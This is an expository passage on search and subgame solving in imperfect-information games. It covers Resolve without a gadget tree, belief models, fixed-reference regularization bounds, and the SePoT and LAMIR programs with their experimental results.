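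Hanabi players are all on the same side, but in games with an opponent, extra training can do harm because training from a fixed belief tends towards a predictable best reply to that belief. Kubicek and colleagues studied two protections against this. One is a version of Resolve's gadget game that doesn't require listing the histories in the subgame, and the other is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference strategy.

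### Resolve without building the gadget game

In Resolve, the opponent can stop at the start of the subgame and collect her alternate value, or continue into it. DeepStack writes this game out and solves it with CFR, which is impossible when the subgame has too many histories. Kubicek and colleagues instead give the opponent a small temporary network that decides only whether she stops or continues. The program trains this network together with the copy of its main network by repeating four steps:

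1. Draw a history from the start of the subgame, using a belief model.
2. Play from there to the end of the game, with the copy choosing the moves for both players.
3. Compare the opponent's result with the value that the original network estimates for her infoset. Move the temporary network towards continuing if the result was better, and towards stopping if it was worse.
4. Train the copy on this game, multiplying the update by the probability that the temporary network continues.

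Step 4 gives little weight to games that the opponent would have avoided. In biased matching pennies, suppose the blueprint plays heads half the time and training has raised this to 60%. An opponent who chose heads now loses 0.6 on average by continuing and 0.5 by stopping, so the temporary network learns to stop. An opponent who chose tails loses 0.8 on average by continuing and 1 by stopping, so it learns to continue. Most of the weight then falls on games in which she chose tails, so the player learns to play heads less often again.

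Maxmargin would be harder to imitate than Resolve, where the opponent always has two options. In Maxmargin, she chooses among all her infosets at the start of the subgame, and a program that only samples histories has no count of them.

The safety proof for Resolve holds for any solver that reaches an equilibrium of the gadget game, but a few seconds of training may not be enough to reach one. Like Obscuro, the program also departs from the proof by using an estimated value for stopping instead of the value of a best response. At later decisions, the program has to continue from the weights it has trained, because returning to the blueprint would make the new subgame inconsistent with the moves it has already made.

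### Histories from a belief model

The belief model is a transformer, the type of network that language models use. Given the player's infoset or the public state, it generates a sequence of moves and chance events leading to it, one action at a time. Ataraxos's belief network predicts the types of Stratego pieces, whereas a model that generates moves needs no special design for each game.

For unsafe subgame solving, the model can learn from ordinary games between copies of the blueprint. Resolve needs a distribution that leaves out the opponent's contribution to the reach probability, so the program weights each training example by 1/y(h), where y(h) is that contribution for history h.

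Suppose the model learns from equilibrium games of Kuhn poker in which the first player checked and the second player bet. The second player always bets a king and bets a jack one time in three, so the games contain three times as many kings as jacks. Giving kings a weight of 1 and jacks a weight of 3 makes them count equally in training. But she never bets a queen in equilibrium, and no weight can restore a history that never occurs. Resolve needs that history because a real opponent might bet a queen. The blueprint must therefore play every action at least occasionally, and very rare actions get very large weights, which makes training noisy.

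Kubicek and colleagues compared the models with the exact distributions in small games. The weighted model was sometimes more accurate than the unweighted one, mostly for strong blueprints in Goofspiel. They suggest this is because strong play makes many histories very unlikely, and probabilities close to zero are hard for a network to learn.

As with the fine-tuned belief models in Hanabi, the belief model must change during play. If training at an earlier decision doubled how often the program bluffs, a belief model that still followed the blueprint would sample half as many bluffs as it should. Kubicek and colleagues keep training the belief model alongside the strategy because the mismatch could otherwise grow with every decision in a long game.

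### How far a fixed reference strategy allows play to move

The main network learns through Regularized Nash Dynamics, which Perolat and colleagues developed for DeepNash. Whenever a player takes action a, the method subtracts α · log(π(a)/ρ(a)) from her reward and adds the same amount to her opponent's. Here π is her strategy, ρ is the reference strategy and α is the weight of the penalty. The method therefore penalizes her for playing an action more often than the reference strategy does. During ordinary training, it replaces the reference strategy from time to time with the players' current strategy, so the solutions of the penalized game gradually approach an equilibrium of the original game.

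If the reference strategy stays fixed, it limits how far any amount of training can move the players. Let ε be the exploitability of the reference strategies, added up over both players, and let π₁ and π₂ be the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. Kubicek and colleagues prove that

KL(π₁, ρ₁) + KL(π₂, ρ₂) ≤ ε/α.

The proof uses the fact that, at this equilibrium, neither player would gain by returning to her reference strategy, even though that would remove her penalty. Her penalty is therefore at most what she would lose in the original game by returning. The two players' losses add up to what π₁ wins against ρ₂ minus what ρ₁ wins against π₂. That difference can't exceed ε, because ε measures what the best responses to both reference strategies would win. The two penalties therefore total at most ε, so if the reference strategies are already an equilibrium, they don't change.

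A second theorem turns this into a limit on exploitability. If R is the largest absolute payoff, the new strategies' exploitability in the original game, again added up over both players, is at most

ε + R · √(4ε/α).

This bound is loose. In rock-paper-scissors with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.2 (the weight used in the experiments), the bound is about 0.65, while the worst possible total is 2. To guarantee a total of 0.1, ε would have to be about 0.0005. The theorems also treat a strategy as probabilities for complete plans or sequences of actions, whereas the network sets probabilities separately at each infoset.

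The bound on exploitability covers a whole game in which the program changes both players' strategies together. If the program applies the method to a subgame with a fixed belief, the bound holds only inside that subgame. It does not limit exploitability in the full game once the program merges the new strategy with the rest of its play.

Suppose the second player in rock-paper-scissors believes that the first player chose paper 34% of the time and rock and scissors 33% each. Her reference strategy plays all three equally often, which is perfect in the full game. Against this belief, scissors earns 0.01, paper 0 and rock −0.01, and training to convergence gives:

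| Penalty weight α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31.7% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 0.017 |
| 0.02 | 18.6% | 30.7% | 50.7% | 0.20 |
| 0.002 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.99 |

The strategy in the last row earns almost all of the 0.01 available inside the subgame but loses nearly every time to an opponent who plays rock. Kubicek and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the weight in this game.

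The limit on change is still useful in practice. If the blueprint is good, changing it in any one subgame gains little, so a penalty of reasonable size outweighs the gain and keeps the strategy close to the blueprint. The limit applies whether a subgame covers the public state or starts only from the player's own infoset, whereas gadget games need extra conditions to stay safe when they leave histories out. A fixed reference strategy limits change however long training continues, unlike the step size in the single update of Sokota and colleagues.

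### Tests where exploitability is computable

Kubicek and colleagues first trained at a single decision in rock-paper-scissors and biased matching pennies. The blueprints' exploitability was already below 0.02, so training could easily damage them but hardly improve them. With a fixed belief and a moving reference strategy, play drifted to an exploitable best response. Fixing the reference strategy prevented this. With the gadget, exploitability first rose, because the temporary network starts out random, and then settled slightly above the blueprint's. Kubicek and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to errors in the estimated value of stopping.

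They then tested five-card Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Battleship on a two-by-two board with a single ship of two squares. For each game they took one blueprint from near the start of training, one from the middle and one from the end. The program trained for 2, 5 or 10 seconds at every decision point, and the resulting strategies together formed a strategy for the whole game. The comparison covered four methods:

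- the gadget, starting from the whole public state
- unsafe solving from the whole public state, with a fixed reference strategy
- unsafe solving from the player's own infoset, also with a fixed reference strategy
- a single update, using the extra time to estimate the values of actions more accurately.

All four improved the highly exploitable blueprints, and the gadget improved them most. This was unexpected, since unsafe solving with CFR often does better than Resolve when the blueprint is poor. One reason is that the fixed reference strategy limits unsafe solving. Another is that Regularized Nash Dynamics tends to keep every action's probability above zero, and *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* had found that Resolve does better if the opponent enters every infoset at least occasionally.

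With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, the gadget made play slightly more exploitable, even with more time. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that training stopped short of equilibrium in the early subgames and that the errors accumulated through the later ones. The sampled histories, sampled games and estimated stopping values also add noise, which can outweigh the gains from further training when the blueprint is nearly perfect.

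### Matches in larger games

In larger games, the researchers could only test the program by playing matches. They used ten-card Goofspiel and Battleship on 7×7 and 10×10 boards, and trained five blueprints for each game, each for 72 hours on a graphics processor. The program then had 10 or 30 seconds per decision. Its opponent was a blueprint from a different training run, so the program couldn't take advantage of knowing its opponent's exact strategy. The opponent spent the same amount of time continuing its ordinary training from the start of the game, which makes the comparison fairer than a match against a fixed network.

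Every method that trained for many steps did better than the single update, which gained only a little in Battleship. The best methods there won more than 80% of their games. Unsafe solving often beat the gadget, possibly because multiplying the updates by the probability of continuing slows the gadget's learning. Increasing the time from 10 to 30 seconds helped the methods that started from the whole public state but seemed to hurt the one that started from the player's own infoset. This last effect is uncertain because each result is based on between 300 and 1,500 games, and 300 games leave a margin of error of up to about six percentage points.

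They also tried two simpler opponents on the seven-by-seven board. One moved at random, and the other shot in a checkerboard pattern suited to the smallest remaining ship and, after a hit, tried to sink the ship it had hit as quickly as possible. The three longer training methods again clearly improved on the blueprint, and the single update improved on it less, but the test showed no clear difference among the three longer methods.

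The program discards its new weights after each game. In early experiments, training for one subgame changed how the network played in others, because they all share the same weights, and the program got worse overall.

One possible reason extra time hurt is that the simulated opponent knew the player's secrets, as it did when infoset tree search played hidden noughts and crosses. Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023), in *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, give an example from a small game of Battleship. Each player has one ship left, which could be in either of two positions. The opponent needs two hits to win and the player needs three, so an opponent who knew where the player's ship was would always win. The longer a program trains in such a subgame, the better its simulated opponent can use this knowledge.

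### Look-ahead on top of a trained network

This position also shows why a trained network needs search. Only five squares are worth shooting at, but after three days of training with Regularized Nash Dynamics, a network chose them less than 45% of the time.

To correct such mistakes, Kubíček, Burch and Lisý built SePoT, which trains a network as usual and searches with CFR during play. Its search stops at a depth limit, where the opponent chooses among several strategies for the rest of the game, as in the poker program Modicum. SePoT finds these strategies by recording the directions in which training pushes the network's play, then shifting that play a fixed distance in each of ten typical directions. A second network learns to predict the payoff of each strategy from every history. It learns from the games the main network already plays, so training involves no search.

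The second network also supplies the alternate values for Resolve. DeepStack takes these from its previous search, so it has to search at every decision from the start of the game, including those where the public state is largest. SePoT can play from its network and start searching only once the public state is small enough. In Leduc hold'em and five-card Goofspiel, play was only slightly more exploitable with the second network's values than with values from earlier searches.

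In the tests, SePoT searched whenever the subgame had fewer than 100,000 histories. It played over 100,000 games per game type against networks trained without the additional part:

| Game | Histories in the full game | Average reward per game |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 8 cards, random prize order | 9 × 10¹³ | 0.031 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, fixed prize order | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.035 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, random prize order | 3 × 10²⁸ | 0.014 |
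| Battleship, 3×3 | About 10¹⁴ | 0.065 |
| Battleship, 5×5 | About 10⁵⁷ | 0.835 |
| Battleship, 7×7 | About 10¹³⁸ | 0.421 |

If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, a reward of 0.835 means winning about 92% of games. The size of the full game doesn't decide how much search helps. Every shot in Battleship reveals something, which makes many subgames small. In Goofspiel, most subgames stayed above the size limit, so SePoT seldom searched.

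### Compressing the public state

SePoT has to know the rules and list every history in the public state. LAMIR, the program in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, needs neither during play. It follows MuZero, a program that learned its own model of chess, Go and other games and then searched in that model. A search with hidden information must keep track of what both players know, so LAMIR's model has these parts:

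- a network that turns an infoset into a list of numbers
- a network that takes one such list for each player, along with both players' moves, and predicts the next two lists, the reward and whether the game is over
- a network that predicts which moves are legal.

All of them learn from complete games, in which a simulator shows what really happened. The simulator isn't available during play.

This model alone would still contain every infoset in the public state, so LAMIR allows at most L groups of infosets per player in any public state. One network takes the public state and outputs L representatives for each player, and another assigns every real infoset to one of them. Infosets tend to be grouped together if they are similar in some chosen property, such as their legal moves or what the trained strategy does there. Earlier poker programs also grouped similar hands, but they usually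 relied on expert knowledge or analysed every infoset beforehand, whereas LAMIR forms its groups during training.

During play, LAMIR builds a subgame from these groups, looks one move ahead for both players and solves it with 1,000 passes of CFR. At the edge of the subgame, each player chooses among ten strategies for the rest of the game, similar to SePoT's. LAMIR then finds the group containing its real infoset and plays that group's strategy. For the next decision it uses Resolve, with alternate values from the search it has just done. If each player has A possible moves, there are at most L² · A² · 10² final outcomes. With L = 20 groups and A = 15 moves, this limit is nine million, however many histories the real public state contains.

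The main tests used Goofspiel, where the size of the public state is a serious problem. Each player holds cards numbered from 1 to N and bids one of them secretly for each prize. The players learn who won the prize but never see each other's bids, so the number of possible hands and past bids grows quickly. Some decisions had over 10¹⁸ possible states. With 20 groups, LAMIR searched at all of them. It played more than 100,000 games against networks trained with Regularized Nash Dynamics for the same number of games, and won these shares:

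| Infosets grouped by | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| The trained strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

For comparison, the paper reports a 52% win rate for SePoT in the 13-card game. LAMIR won in every column, but the 80% comes from one way of grouping in one game, and neither way was always better. It is also hard to predict which will work best. In separate tests on smaller versions of Goofspiel, grouping by legal moves lost information needed for good play, yet it did best in the two largest games.

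These matches, like those of SePoT and the longer training methods, measure progress against one kind of opponent. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) presents evidence that generic methods for training a strategy network are strong in such games. Regularized Nash Dynamics may therefore not be the strongest baseline, and search could gain less over a better one.

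In games small enough to compute exploitability, LAMIR was less exploitable than the network it trained alongside, provided it had enough groups. In five-card Goofspiel, the largest public state has 30 infosets per player. With 30 groups and a property that uniquely identifies every infoset, the model reproduced the game almost exactly, and most of the remaining exploitability came from errors in the predicted rewards. In Oshi-Zumo, where players bid coins to push a wrestler off a board, five groups were enough to model the game perfectly, although a public state can contain 625 infosets.

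LAMIR's model has no chance events, so LAMIR needed the real rules for the card deals in Leduc hold'em. Leduc has six private cards but only three ranks, and the suits don't matter, so three groups should suffice. With five groups, LAMIR still beat the trained network, but with fewer it played worse, which suggests that the learned grouping isn't yet very good.

Grouping can also make a player forget. Two infosets that she can tell apart now may later fall into the same group, and CFR's convergence proof assumes players remember everything. A weaker result covers some games with forgetting, including Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo after LAMIR's grouping. It doesn't cover Battleship, Stratego or Fog of War chess, and the paper reports no tests on those games.
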